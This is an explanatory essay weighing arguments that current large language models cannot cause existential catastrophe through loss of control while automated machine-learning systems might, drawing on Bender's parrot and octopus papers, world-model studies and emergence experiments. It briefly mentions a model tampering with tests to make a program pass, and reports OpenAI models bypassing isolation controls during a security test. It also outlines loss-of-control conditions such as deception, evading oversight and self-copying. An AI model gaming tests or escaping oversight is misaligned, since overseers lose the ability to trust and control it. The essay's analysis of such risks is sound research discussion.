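# Why current large language models may not pose existential risk, and the case that automated machine-learning systems could

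## The two claims and the terms they use

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that learns to predict text and that developers usually train further to follow instructions and solve problems. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in late 2022 introduced such models to the general public. It also drew wide attention to whether artificial intelligence could end human civilisation, a question that a fairly small circle of researchers had discussed until then. Alan Turing had already written in 1951 that people should expect thinking machines to take control at some stage. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good described the route that still dominates the debate, in which a machine that is better than people at designing machines designs a better one, which does the same again.

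One popular answer runs two claims together: some form of automated machine learning might threaten humanity's future, but the "stochastic parrots" now on sale do not. (The phrase dates from 2021 and describes systems that combine words by probability without reference to meaning.) Separated, the claims are these:

- Claim A: current LLMs cannot cause an existential catastrophe through loss of control.
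- Claim B: a more capable automated machine-learning system could.

In automated machine learning, software does part or all of the work of designing, training and improving models. The term covers everything from tools that tune a few settings to systems that would carry out AI research from start to finish, and claim B concerns the latter.

A is a denial, so one workable route to catastrophe would refute it. B is only a claim of possibility, so a person can accept it and still think the chance is one in a thousand. An opponent of B has to argue that nobody could build such a system, or that people would always keep control of it.

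### Who holds which

Evan Hubinger, who leads research at the AI company Anthropic on alignment, or getting AI systems to pursue what people intend, holds something close to both claims. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in September 2026, after a colleague resigned in protest at the race to build more powerful systems, Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. A Chinese news item on the same exchange, *Anthropic研究员称AI未来十年“灭绝人类”概率超10%* (TMTPost, 2026), reports that Hubinger called the risk from present models low and was more worried about superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability in nearly every field. Hubinger's concern was that it would arise through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do the same work better. Hubinger's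 view of present models is a softened form of claim A, since "low" is weaker than "cannot".

The computer scientist Yann LeCun comes closest to accepting A and rejecting B. He is one of the sceptics who, as the blogger Scott Alexander describes them in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, see LLMs as a wrong turning on the way to general intelligence. He also argues that even a superintelligent machine would have no drive to preserve itself unless someone programmed one in. That argument removes one motive for resisting people but doesn't show that B is false. Other experts reject B more directly. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence with an advisory panel from over 30 countries and international organisations, describes some who think AI will never gain the necessary abilities and others who trust monitoring to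 catch dangerous behaviour in time.

Denials of A are harder to find. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources who saw the gap between AI's power and human control widening dangerously fast. But saying a model is too unsafe to release is a much weaker claim than saying it could end humanity.

| | Accepts B | Rejects B |
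|---|---|---|
| **Accepts A** | Evan Hubinger, with "low" risk in place of "cannot" | Yann LeCun, approximately |
| **Rejects A** | No clear named holder; the employees in Mills come closest | No known holder |

The unoccupied position is odd but coherent. Someone could think that present models are already dangerous because companies connect them to important systems before the models are reliable, and also that attempts to automate AI research will stall before producing anything more capable.

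### From text prediction to agents

Claim A is about large language models, and the way developers build them has changed a good deal since the argument began.

A neural network consists of layers of simple units joined by connections, each with a numerical strength called its weight. Nearly all leading LLMs use a 2017 design called the transformer, whose "attention" mechanism determines which parts of the preceding text matter most at each point. In the first stage of training, called pre-training, developers run enormous quantities of text through the network. At each step, the network assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. Developers usually measure its error as the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the one that actually came next. A probability of 0.2 gives an error of about 1.6, and a probability of 0.9 gives an error of about 0.1. An algorithm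 then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. According to Bengio and colleagues, this stage takes weeks or months of computing on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a base model, which continues whatever text it is given. Given a question, a base model may produce an answer or a list of further questions, since both occur in its training data.

Post-training makes the base model more useful. Developers first fine-tune it on examples of the behaviour they want. They then apply reinforcement learning, in which good outputs receive a reward and the weights shift to make such outputs more likely. The reward can reflect human judgements of the answers or, for mathematics and programming, an automatic check that the result is correct or the code passes its tests. The automatic check matters for the later argument about parrots, because it rewards success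 at a task rather than resemblance to anything a person wrote. Developers also use rewards of this kind to train models to write out intermediate steps, a "chain of thought", before answering.

The last step needs no change to the weights. An AI agent is a model that software connects to tools and runs in a loop. The software gives the model a goal and a list of available actions, such as searching the web or running a command. The model outputs text, and the software carries out the action it specifies and adds the result to the model's input for the next round. An LLM working as an agent still only produces text, but that text now has effects because a program executes it.

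When Emily Bender and colleagues coined "stochastic parrot" in 2021, the first of these stages was in place and the others mostly were not. Astral Codex Ten dates the transformer to 2017, chatbots trained with human feedback to 2022 and chain of thought to 2024. Researchers had experimented with human feedback on language models before 2021, but the models the public knew were base models, and agents came into wide use later still. Whether the description was fair at the time is a separate question from whether it fits what developers have since added.

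### Existential risk and loss of control

The usual definition of existential risk, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, covers the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth and any permanent and drastic destruction of that life's potential for a good future. Under this definition, a war that killed a billion people would not qualify if the survivors could rebuild, but a regime that nobody could ever remove might, even if everyone survived under it.

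Bengio and colleagues count a case as loss of control only if one or more AI systems "operate outside of anyone's control" and people could regain control only at enormous cost, or not at all. Other definitions are looser. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), loss of control means that people lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, whether or not they can regain it. A model that defeated its shutdown command for an hour, until an engineer cut the power, could count under the European definition but would not count under the stricter one, which Claim A uses. Much of the disagreement over recent incidents comes from people using different definitions.

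Even in the strict sense, loss of control need not be existential. The scenarios vary in severity, and the most severe are the marginalisation or extinction of humanity. A defender of A can therefore argue either that people would not lose control of a current model, or that they would survive and recover if they did.

Bengio and colleagues list three conditions that must all hold for people to lose control of an AI system. The system would need sufficient capabilities, including long-range planning, deception, evading oversight and copying itself to new computers. It would need a propensity to use them against human control, either because someone directed it to or because of misalignment, a mismatch between what a system pursues and what its developers or users intend. And people would have to deploy it somewhere that gave it access and opportunity. Claim A is true if any one of these conditions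 is missing, but how secure it is depends on which one. An incapable model stays harmless even when somebody handles it carelessly. If a model is capable but well-behaved, or capable but confined, A depends on training that worked or on a barrier that holds, and one bad decision could suddenly make it false.

Claim A is about loss of control, not deliberate misuse. Bengio and colleagues classify help with cyberattacks or biological weapons as malicious use, and loss of control as a malfunction. If a terrorist gets instructions for a pathogen from a chatbot, the chatbot is doing what its user wants, and the terrorist is responsible for any catastrophe that follows. Someone can therefore accept claim A and still think LLMs are dangerous in criminal hands. The two categories overlap when a person deliberately instructs an AI system to escape all human control, including that person's own, since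 this is misuse that could end in loss of control. Bengio and colleagues also distinguish a "passive" form of loss of control, in which people hand over so many decisions to AI that they gradually lose control without any system acting to undermine it. Claim A covers only the active form, in which a system does act to undermine human control.

### What "current" has meant

In Noahpinion's *LLMs are not going to destroy the human race* (2023), the economics writer Noah Smith defended claim A for ChatGPT and Microsoft's Bing chatbot. Smith considered ways humanity might die out fairly quickly, including nuclear war, engineered disease and killer robots, and found no plausible way for a chatbot to cause any of them. Such models ran only when prompted, took in little besides text, and could not deal with a banking system or change their internet address "unless that's exactly what we build and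 train them to do". That exception has become important because developers of agents connect models to outside systems. Another of Smith's arguments has held up better: a rogue model would have to wipe out humanity as one of its very first misdeeds, because anything smaller would put people on guard. Smith left claim B open, allowing that a future artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do everything people can do, and do it better, "might indeed kill us all".

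"Current" refers to different systems depending on when a source was published. In 2024 Sheng Lu, Harish Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues, at universities in Darmstadt and Bath, published tests of whether the language models then open to study could acquire skills without instruction. In May 2024 the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* recorded broad agreement among experts that the systems then known posed no significant risk of loss of control, because their capabilities were limited. According to its successor, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), only capabilities "significantly surpassing those of current systems" would put control at risk. The 2026 edition, based on evidence published before December 2025, again judged that current systems fell short of such capabilities. At that time, agents could reliably complete some programming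 tasks that take a person about half an hour.

By September 2026, "current" models included OpenAI models that had bypassed the controls meant to isolate them during a security test and compromised parts of another company's systems, as Hall recounts in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* (2026). Some statements from that autumn treat risk as a matter of degree. Hubinger spoke of low risk, and *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (October 2026) found "weak plausibility" for loss-of-control scenarios and treated that as a reason to continue monitoring.

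So successive versions of claim A use the same wording but are about different machines. The earlier versions may all have been true, but that only modestly supports the next one, because the capabilities they depended on have kept growing. A statement of claim A therefore needs a date. It also needs to specify whose models it covers, because the employees in Mills's article were worried about systems the public has never used.

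### "This model cannot" and "no model of this kind ever could"

Some people mean claim A in a much stronger sense, as a permanent limit on all LLMs. Tests of a particular model can support the claim about current LLMs, but they cannot establish a permanent limit, which requires an argument that something in the method itself limits what any LLM can do.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, believes in such a ceiling. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes predicts that LLMs will never reach superintelligence, even if developers add images and sound, reinforcement learning or agent software. Byrnes also doesn't expect them ever to found a company and grow it to a billion dollars in yearly revenue without human help. Human brains can do that kind of thing, so some learning algorithm must be able to, and Byrnes expects researchers to find one eventually. Getting from its first impressive results to superintelligence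 might then take as little as 0 to 30 person-years of work. Byrnes thus combines a strong limit on LLMs with an alarming version of claim B. The argument from the brain shows that a powerful algorithm exists, but it leaves open whether LLMs could reach the same level another way. Byrnes states the ceiling on LLMs as a belief and does not argue for it in the essay.

The *Personal Statement on AI Risk*, by an OpenAI researcher with over fifteen years in the field, starts from similar observations but reaches the opposite view of LLMs. It grants that they need far more data than people do to become competent, and that after training they are frozen and learn only superficially. The researcher once expected language models to mature into a bounded and harmless technology, as earlier approaches to AI had, but no longer thinks these defects do much to limit the danger from further progress along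 present lines. A system that learns inefficiently can still become very powerful if its developers can afford to train it. The catastrophe the statement describes depends on future models reaching a threshold, so the researcher rejects the permanent form of claim A but not the dated one.

Even if Byrnes is right about the ceiling, that does not by itself make the danger in claim B remote, as Alexander argues in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*. Alexander uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something that has lasted a given time will probably last about as long again. In its simplest form, if the last breakthrough was *t* years ago, the chance of another within the next *x* years is *x*/(*t* + *x*). Nine years after the transformer, that gives an even chance of an equally large advance within nine years and a 25% chance within three. For an advance as large as modern deep learning, which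 Alexander dates to 2010, the chance reaches 25% after about five years. These figures are rough, because the rule uses no information about AI and the answer depends on which past breakthroughs one counts, but they are enough to support Alexander's point. Byrnes's own guess for the arrival of AGI is "probably 5–25 years".

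## The argument that language models lack understanding

One popular argument for claim A is that a system that doesn't know what its own words mean can hardly take over the world. This argument doesn't depend on testing any particular model. People who make it usually draw on two papers that the linguist Emily Bender wrote with colleagues in 2020 and 2021. Neither paper reaches that conclusion, and the 2021 paper comes close to the opposite one.

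### The octopus

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), objected to describing language models as "understanding" language. They define form as the observable part of language, such as marks on paper or bytes in a file. A communicative intent is what a speaker wants to convey, and it concerns something outside language. For example, someone who says "Open the window!" has a real window in mind. Meaning is then a set M ⊆ E × I of pairs (*e*, *i*), where *e* is an expression and *i* is an intent that a speaker can use *e* to convey. Understanding an expression means working out *i* from *e*, but a collection of text contains only expressions, not intents.

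The thought experiment illustrates this gap. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and send each other messages along an undersea telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns. After listening long enough, it can predict how B will reply to almost anything A sends. One day O cuts the cable and starts answering in B's place.

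O handles small talk well because A's pleasantries resemble earlier ones. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building it, and asks what B thinks of it. O knows which words tend to appear near "coconut" but has no idea what a coconut is, and couldn't build the catapult. O can still send the sort of praise B used to send, and this may well satisfy A, because A supplies the meaning. Finally, a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and begs for advice on making a weapon. O has nothing useful to send, because nothing it has overheard links the words to actual sticks or bears.

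More listening would not help, because the cable never carried what was missing. Bender and Koller also give a software version, in which a model is trained on the text of Java programs, without ever being shown what the programs do, and is then asked to run one. They agree that this test is ridiculous and unfair, and say the unfairness is their point.

Bender and Koller accept that a model could learn some meaning if its training data pair language with something else, such as photographs or signs of whether a conversation succeeded. They also concede that public Java code includes unit tests, which match inputs to expected outputs, and that a learner able to recognise and interpret those tests would have "partial grounding". That concession matters more now than it did in 2020, because developers reward models in post-training for writing code that passes tests when a computer runs it.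 The octopus thought experiment shows a limit on learning from form alone, which is no longer the only way companies train their models.

The argument also conflates a definition with a prediction. The prediction is that O will eventually fail, because people constantly have new things to say and O would have to "memorize infinitely many stimulus-response pairs" to keep up. That prediction has held up poorly, since chatbots now cope with a great many questions that nobody has asked before. The definition is harder to refute. Bender and Koller write that if a system learned to translate accurately from text in two languages, with no translations to learn from, they would conclude that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. This is consistent, but if a model can do a task perfectly without understanding, then its lack of understanding can't be used to predict which tasks it will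 fail at, whereas claim A is about what models can do. The paper is still contested enough that *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus* (Guerzhoy, 2024) offers materials for teaching undergraduates about the controversy, including counter-arguments.

### The parrot

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) is mostly about the problems with making language models ever larger, including energy use, prejudice in text from the web, and datasets too big for anyone to document. Bender and colleagues also explain why people mistake the models' output for meaningful speech. People make sense of words by automatically imagining the beliefs and intentions of whoever produced them, even when there is no such person. On this account, a language model's output isn't based on an intention to communicate, "any model of the world" or a picture of what the reader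 is thinking. They describe the model as haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms from its training data, using probabilities of how they combine, "without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot".

The denials in that passage differ in strength. Few people would say that a base model continuing a paragraph has something it wants to tell the reader. The denial that it has "any model of the world" is a stronger claim, and researchers can test it. Salvaggio (2026), a sympathetic reader, goes through the passage line by line in *🎯🦜* and suggests that a language model might have a model of its own closed world, made of patterns in how people talk. Salvaggio finds the denial about the reader's state of mind the hardest to accept, since an industry now tunes these systems to please an imagined reader.

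Bender and Margaret Mitchell, two co-authors of the original paper, returned to the phrase "stochastic parrot" in 2026. Bender's *Stochastic Parrots: Frequently Unasked Questions* says the phrase is a description, not an argument or an empirical hypothesis, and that it never applied to "AI" as a whole. Mitchell's *No, AI Is Not a Stochastic Parrot* separates LLMs from the larger systems that developers build around them. Under that distinction, the phrase applies to the model that produces text but not to the software that runs commands contained in the text.

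In an encyclopedia article in *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) still describes the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini as at bottom only manipulating linguistic form. Bender also denies that "AI" names any coherent set of technologies, because people apply the term to protein-structure software, chess programs and chatbots. But a description of how a system produces text doesn't set a limit on what happens when someone connects the text to a computer. Deriving claim A from this description requires further premises.

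### Why Bender rejects talk of existential risk

Bender's reasons for dismissing existential risk concern accountability, ideology and harms that are already happening, and don't depend on the "stochastic parrot" argument. The encyclopedia article covers all these reasons at length, though it doesn't explicitly discuss extinction.

Bender argues that when an organisation lets software make a decision, the people responsible become harder to identify but are no less responsible. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister announced that a chatbot called Diella would count as a cabinet minister and decide public tenders. Bender writes that such decisions may be purely mechanical but far more likely need judgement, in which case elected people are shirking it. A story in which "the AI" seizes power similarly attributes to a machine what should be attributed to a company. *How to talk about "AI"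 without adding to the anthropomorphization* (Bender and Inie, 2026) therefore recommends wording that gives agency to the people who use a system and not to the system.

The objection to ideology draws on work by Timnit Gebru, a co-author of the parrot paper, and Émile Torres. They trace the pursuit of artificial general intelligence to a group of movements with roots in eugenics that give little weight to the suffering of people alive today compared with vast numbers of simulated people in the far future. Bender also points to harms that are already happening, including badly paid data work, surveillance, and data centres' demand for power and water. Gebru was still making a related case in November 2026 as a guest on Duran's podcast, in *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)* (Duran, 2026). Duran asks her whether the apocalyptic story is a marketing scheme for seizing resources and consolidating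 power.

Much of this could be true even if claim A is false. A company might exaggerate a danger to impress investors, and the danger might still exist. The executive who is to blame for a system might be unable to switch it off. Bender's reasons bear on who should answer for AI and which of its problems deserve attention first.

### From "parrot" to "harmless"

The popular inference needs more than the authors supply. Written out, it goes like this:

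1. Current LLMs combine word forms by probability, without reference to meaning.
2. A system that works this way has no intentions and no model of the world.
3. A system with no intentions and no model of the world cannot take control away from people.
4. So current LLMs cannot cause an existential catastrophe through loss of control.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but premise 1 fits the base models of 2021 much better than the products now on sale, as The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026) points out. Training against the results of running code supplies information beyond form, even by Bender and Koller's own standard. How far beyond is open to dispute, because passing tests connects a program to a computer's behaviour, not to physical objects such as the coconuts in their example.

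Connecting a model to tools doesn't obviously help it to understand, either. Salvaggio gives the example of a chatbot that can look up whether a train has left the station. The train's status still reaches the model as text, and the model responds with more text. This seems a fair point about meaning, but danger depends more on where the output goes, and an AI agent's output goes to software that carries it out. Salvaggio's view has also changed, and *on flocks*, in Cybernetic Forests, describes "stepping back from the stochastic parrot frame" for agentic systems, in favour of "stochastic flocks".

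Premise 3 ties danger to intentions and a model of the world. A chess engine, which is much simpler than a language model, helps to test that premise. It has nothing to communicate and doesn't know what a queen or losing is, yet it beats the best human players. Its moves serve a goal because a scoring rule selects them. So a program can outplay people without communicative intent or any understanding of language.

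A computer worm can escape control with even less understanding. In November 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a program that copied itself from machine to machine across the early internet. It contained a few methods of breaking in and nothing resembling a model of the world. It copied itself far more often than Morris had intended and clogged thousands of computers before their administrators could stop it.

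"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" gives examples of harm from systems that, in the view of Bender, Gebru and colleagues, understand nothing. Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after translation software turned "good morning" into "attack them". Extremists could use a language model to fill a message board with little effort, so that recruits feel they have company. In cases like these, the lack of understanding is part of the danger, because readers assume that somebody meant the words and will answer for them. The paper ends with a warning that applications built to mimic people believably bring "risk of extreme harms", by which it means social harms well short of extinction.

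Still, people defeated the worm by working out how it spread and closing the holes, and it could not adapt. The chess engine can respond to its opponent because it has a perfect model of the game and can compute the result of any sequence of moves from any position. This suggests a better argument for claim A, one that does not rely on meaning or intent. To take control from people and keep it, a system would have to plan against opponents who fight back. Planning means working out what different actions would lead to, and a system with no model of the world cannot do that. The argument fits the conditions for loss of control that Bengio and colleagues set out, which include long-range planning and evading oversight. It also depends almost entirely on premise 2, which is partly an empirical claim.

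### Do language models contain models of the world?

*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), following earlier work, defines a world model as a representation or mapping of a world, ideally one that preserves its structure. Researchers have mostly looked for world models in small transformers trained on small worlds whose structure they already know.

The best-known case is Othello-GPT, from *Emergent World Representations* (2022). Othello is a board game in which players flip each other's discs. The researchers trained a transformer to predict the next move in written records of games, but never gave it the rules or showed it a board, so its situation was close to the octopus's. They then trained probes, small classifiers that infer a fact from a network's internal activity, and found that the probes could identify the contents of each square. To check that the network used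 this information, they altered the internal activity to represent a different position, and the predicted moves changed to suit the new board.

A follow-up, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), found that the network's encoding of the board was simpler than it had seemed. The network recorded each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" relative to the player about to move, whereas earlier researchers had looked for black and white. With the right labels, researchers could steer the model's play by adding and subtracting vectors. The 2025 re-test, which used about 133,000 championship games and 23.8 million synthetic ones, again supported the idea that language models learn the structure of the game.

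Bender and Koller answer that a network's internal representations lack interpretations, and certainly nothing connects Othello-GPT's board to a physical one. Othello is also a favorable case, because the record of moves determines the position exactly, whereas ordinary text describes the world incompletely and often wrongly. But the argument for claim A can't rely on Bender and Koller's point, because a system needs to track the position to plan an Othello game, and it can do that without having encountered a physical board.

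*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, published by Anthropic in 2025, traced the internal steps by which Claude 3.5 Haiku, a full-sized commercial model, produced particular outputs, including rhyming couplets. Given a first line ending in "grab it", the model activated a representation of "rabbit" before it had written any of the second line, and then wrote a line that ended with that word. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the line ended in "habit". When they inserted "green", the model wrote a line that led up to "green". Choosing a rhyme several words ahead is a very modest plan, but it refutes the idea that a system that outputs one word at a time can't look further than the next one.

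#### The taxi that got lost

The most careful evidence on the other side comes from *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024). The paper first shows that a common test, how often a model makes legal moves in a game, is weak evidence that the model understands the game. Its example is a version of Connect-4 with seven columns, each 1,000 spaces high, in which play continues until the grid is full. A program that picks columns at random uses no information about the board, yet it makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions because columns are rarely full.

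In their own tests, Vafa and colleagues treat the world as a finite set of states with rules for moving between them. If two routes through a city end at the same corner, every continuation that is legal after one is legal after the other. If they end at different corners, some continuation should be legal after only one of them, though the difference may take many turns to appear. The sequence compression test checks whether a model meets the first requirement, and the sequence distinction test checks whether it meets the second.

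The researchers applied the new measures to transformers trained on turn-by-turn directions through Manhattan, a network of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. The models did very well on the ordinary measure, giving a legal next turn nearly 100% of the time, and they usually found the shortest route, but they did badly on the new measures. When the researchers reconstructed the map implied by the models' outputs, it had streets running in physically impossible directions and flyovers crossing other streets. The models' route-finding broke down when they were forced to take detours.

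In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and other colleagues trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits, which it learned to predict well. They then trained it a little further to output the force acting on a planet, which should have been easy if it had learned Newton's laws. The law that best fitted its answers looked nothing like Newton's and changed from one sample of solar systems to another, so the transformer had learned to predict orbits accurately without learning the mechanics that produces them.

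Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) change what the taxi result means in *World Modeling in Transformers*. They examined the internal workings of the most accurate Manhattan model, which had trained on random walks, instead of inferring a map from its mistakes, and they found a good map. At one layer of the network, they could identify 99.6% of the intersections with at least 90% accuracy. They could also change the taxi's position in the model. When they edited the internal signal for its position to a corner next to the destination, the model's next turn went to the destination. This worked at least once for 99.3% of the corners they could test. To test streets, they activated the signal for one intersection, supplied a turn, and checked which intersection's signal grew most. It was the correct one for 76.6% of streets and among the top five for 93.3%. The model also had something like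 a compass that pointed towards the goal. Without it, the taxi still made legal turns but seldom reached distant destinations.

The taxi model had a good map but still drove through buildings because its network represents thousands of intersections in far fewer dimensions, so their representations overlap. When the signal for the true position grows faint, the signal for another intersection can drown it out, and the model makes a turn that would be legal there. This happened mostly on rides unlike those in training. Training rides began nine moves from the destination, while the typical distance was 32 in the test that produced the tangled map. In that test, the model reached 81% of its destinations and made an illegal move on 8.5% of rides. With hostile detours, it made an illegal move on 25.6% of rides. Strengthening the true signal or removing the interference restored much of the performance.

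Beckmann and colleagues also checked the compression test directly. They took 146 pairs of routes that ended at the same corner, 94 of which had failed the test. In every pair, including the failures, the network had registered that both routes ended there. The failures reflected the difficulty of the long ride that followed.

So the model does get lost, as Vafa and colleagues reported, but this was poor evidence that it had no map. The new analysis covers only streets, and it doesn't show that the orbital model represented Newton's laws internally. But one well-examined case is enough to refute the general claim that a system trained only to continue sequences can't contain a usable model of what the sequences are about.

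A defender of claim A can still argue from unreliability. These internal maps fail in unfamiliar conditions, and a struggle with people for control would be extremely unfamiliar. This argument is sensible, and toy models can't refute it, because a network's success in learning Manhattan's streets is little evidence of how well an LLM represents a company's computer systems or the engineers who monitor them. But the argument no longer relies on a permanent lack of understanding, since how often a model loses its place depends on its training, which developers can change. Losing its place may also matter less for an agent that can check the result of each step and correct itself. The taxi model couldn't do this because it predicted each turn from its own earlier output.

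## The argument that language models cannot learn new skills or plan reliably

Claim A can be defended without settling whether LLMs understand meaning. If LLMs can't acquire abilities that nobody taught them, or can't get through a long plan without a fatal mistake, then they can't take control from people. The University of Bath (2024) announced in August that ChatGPT and similar models "cannot learn independently or acquire new skills, meaning they pose no existential threat". The announcement publicised experiments that Lu, Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues ran in Darmstadt and Bath.

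### Skills that nobody taught

The experiments addressed the fear that larger models might gain abilities unexpectedly. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues defined an emergent ability as one that larger models have and smaller ones lack, and that nobody could have predicted by extrapolating from the smaller ones, and they listed 137 examples. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) gives the example of three-digit addition. A model with 6 billion weights got 1% of sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. If addition can appear this way, perhaps planning or deception can too, and developers would find out only after building the model.

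Some researchers think the jumps come from the way people score the tests. If a model gets each digit of a five-digit answer right with probability *p*, it gets the whole answer right with probability *p*⁵, so as *p* climbs steadily from 0.5 to 0.95, the score jumps from 3% to 77%. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues rescored arithmetic tests with a measure that gives partial credit, and reported that the jumps became smooth curves. Berti and colleagues are unconvinced, because for 4237 + 5487 the measure scores 2724 as nearly right, one token away from 9724, though it is wrong by 7,000. They also point to tasks where the jumps remain even with partial credit.

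In 2026, Zhao and colleagues offered a way to reconcile the two sides. They trained 200 to 250 small transformers at each size, differing only in their random starting points, and found that near the critical size some runs had learned the task while the rest had not. The chance of success rose smoothly with size, but any single run looked like a sudden success or a failure. A developer who trains one very large model gets only one run, and so would still be surprised. A smooth curve makes an ability easier to forecast, but the ability is no less dangerous once a model has it.

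Lu and colleagues took a different approach in *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?* (2024). They suspected that most supposed emergent abilities were in-context learning, which means performing a task from examples or instructions in the prompt, with no change to the model's weights. For instance, a base model given "1 + 3 = 5; 7 + 12 = 20; 8 + 3 =" will answer 12, because it has picked up from the two examples that it should add one to every sum.

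"Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?" reports about 1,000 experiments on four families of models (GPT-3, T5, LLaMA and Falcon) across 22 tasks. The main control was to remove the examples from the prompt. The experiments also compared base models with instruction-tuned ones, which developers have trained further on many tasks written as instructions, and used a lenient scoring method that accepted correct answers in unexpected wording. Without examples in the prompt, the models did only slightly better than guessing on 20 of the 22 tasks. The exceptions were a test of knowledge about Hinduism, which a model can pass from memory, and a grammar test with made-up words, which requires a grasp of grammar but little reasoning.

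Instruction-tuned models complicated the argument because they solve many problems without examples. Either the extra training had brought out a real ability to reason, or it had taught the models to use an instruction much as a base model uses a set of examples. Lu and colleagues favoured the second explanation because the tasks that instruction-tuned models could solve without examples overlapped heavily with those that models could solve with them.

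### From following examples to "no existential threat"

In *Large language models are not an existential threat to humanity*, a post for policymakers, Tayyar Madabushi argues confidently for claim A. On this account, in-context learning, memory and fluency together explain what LLMs can and can't do. Completing a task from examples requires somebody to specify the task, clearly and explicitly unless it is very simple. Tayyar Madabushi concludes that the models do not develop abilities of their own accord, and that there is no basis for fearing that a system will autonomously reason and plan its way out of control. The post accepts claim B only grudgingly, allowing that "a completely different technology might present such a risk in the future" but seeing no indication that this is likely or even possible.

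Iryna Gurevych, who led the study with Tayyar Madabushi, was more cautious. In TU Darmstadt's *LLMs* (2024), a press notice whose full headline has "(yet)" after "not", Gurevych says the results "do not mean that AI is not a threat at all". According to Gurevych, they show that the evidence doesn't support the emergence of the complex thinking skills people associate with particular threats. The Bath announcement went further and called the models "inherently controllable, predictable and safe".

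The inference from "somebody must specify the task" to "the model stays under control" is weak, because an instruction can specify a goal and leave the means open. A model explicitly told to get a program to pass its tests could do so by fixing the program or by tampering with the tests. Also, in an AI agent, most of the model's input is its own earlier output and the results of its earlier actions.

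In a follow-up by the same group, *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs*, Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych (2025) instruction-tuned 90 models based on Llama 2 (7 and 13 billion weights) and Mistral (7 billion). In one version, they trained the model to write examples of a task before answering it, then gave those examples to the base model. The base model could use them, which they took as a sign that instruction tuning carries over to new tasks. But if one model can write the examples that another needs, the examples don't have to come from a person.

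The follow-up's main finding was that instruction-tuned models usually did well without examples on the same tasks their base models did well on with examples. On the tasks furthest from the tuning data, the tuned models solved nothing that the base models couldn't. Bigoulaeva and colleagues infer that the text a model first learns from limits what it can do, and that existential worries are therefore overstated. This seems reasonable evidence that instruction tuning adds less than it appears to. But it doesn't show where the limit is, and text from the whole web includes a great deal about computer security and persuasion.

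None of the models in these two studies had tools or had been trained to reason with reinforcement learning. DailyAI's *Study challenges the narrative of AI posing an ‘existential threat’* (2024) nevertheless quotes Lu and colleagues as saying that the results hold for any model that hallucinates or needs careful prompting, "regardless of scale", including GPT-4. That is an extrapolation, and hallucination is a poor guide to where the results apply, because a model can invent a reference in one answer and write working code in the next. Berti and colleagues think the reasoning models that came soon afterwards, such as OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, call the relevance of the findings into question.

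The findings also transfer badly because they concern abilities that appear without training for them, whereas developers now deliberately train models for multi-step reasoning, programming and tool use. A model that learned to find security holes by being rewarded for it can still find them, even though this ability is not emergent in Lu and colleagues' sense.

Tayyar Madabushi's more recent work narrows the claim considerably. In *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI*, revised in October 2026, Bonial, Torgbi and Tayyar Madabushi (2025) reject the description of LLMs as stochastic parrots, partly because models can learn an invented idiom from one definition. A model told that "winking at pringles" means indulging in frivolity can interpret new sentences that use the phrase. They also reject the view that LLMs reason as people do. They propose instead that LLMs work by "context-directed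 extrapolation", in which the prompt selects relevant patterns from the training data and the model extends them. They predict that models will struggle wherever such patterns are weak, as in arithmetic in base 9. They say a model would count against their proposal if it kept applying its knowledge to new problems even when testers had ruled out help from the training data.

Bonial and colleagues still hold that LLMs will never gain agency through in-context learning, and that people who describe models as strategic or deceptive usually mistake the effect of a prompt for an intention. Some of their evidence is old. They give the example of a social-reasoning test that children pass easily, but the best models in that example were versions of Flan-T5, tested in 2023. They also state that their argument covers text-only LLMs, not agents, systems with tools or hybrid designs, because feedback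 and explicit computation can change what a model can do. The current dispute over loss of control involves those excluded systems, so the best-known experimental argument for claim A is no longer meant to cover them.

### Errors that accumulate

LeCun's argument is mathematical and involves no test of any particular model. An LLM produces one token (a word or word fragment) at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. If each token has probability *e* of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones, an answer of *n* tokens is correct with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ, which shrinks exponentially as the answer gets longer. The Japanese notes page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* reproduces the social-media thread in which LeCun made this argument. He wrote that training can make *e* smaller but can't eliminate the problem.

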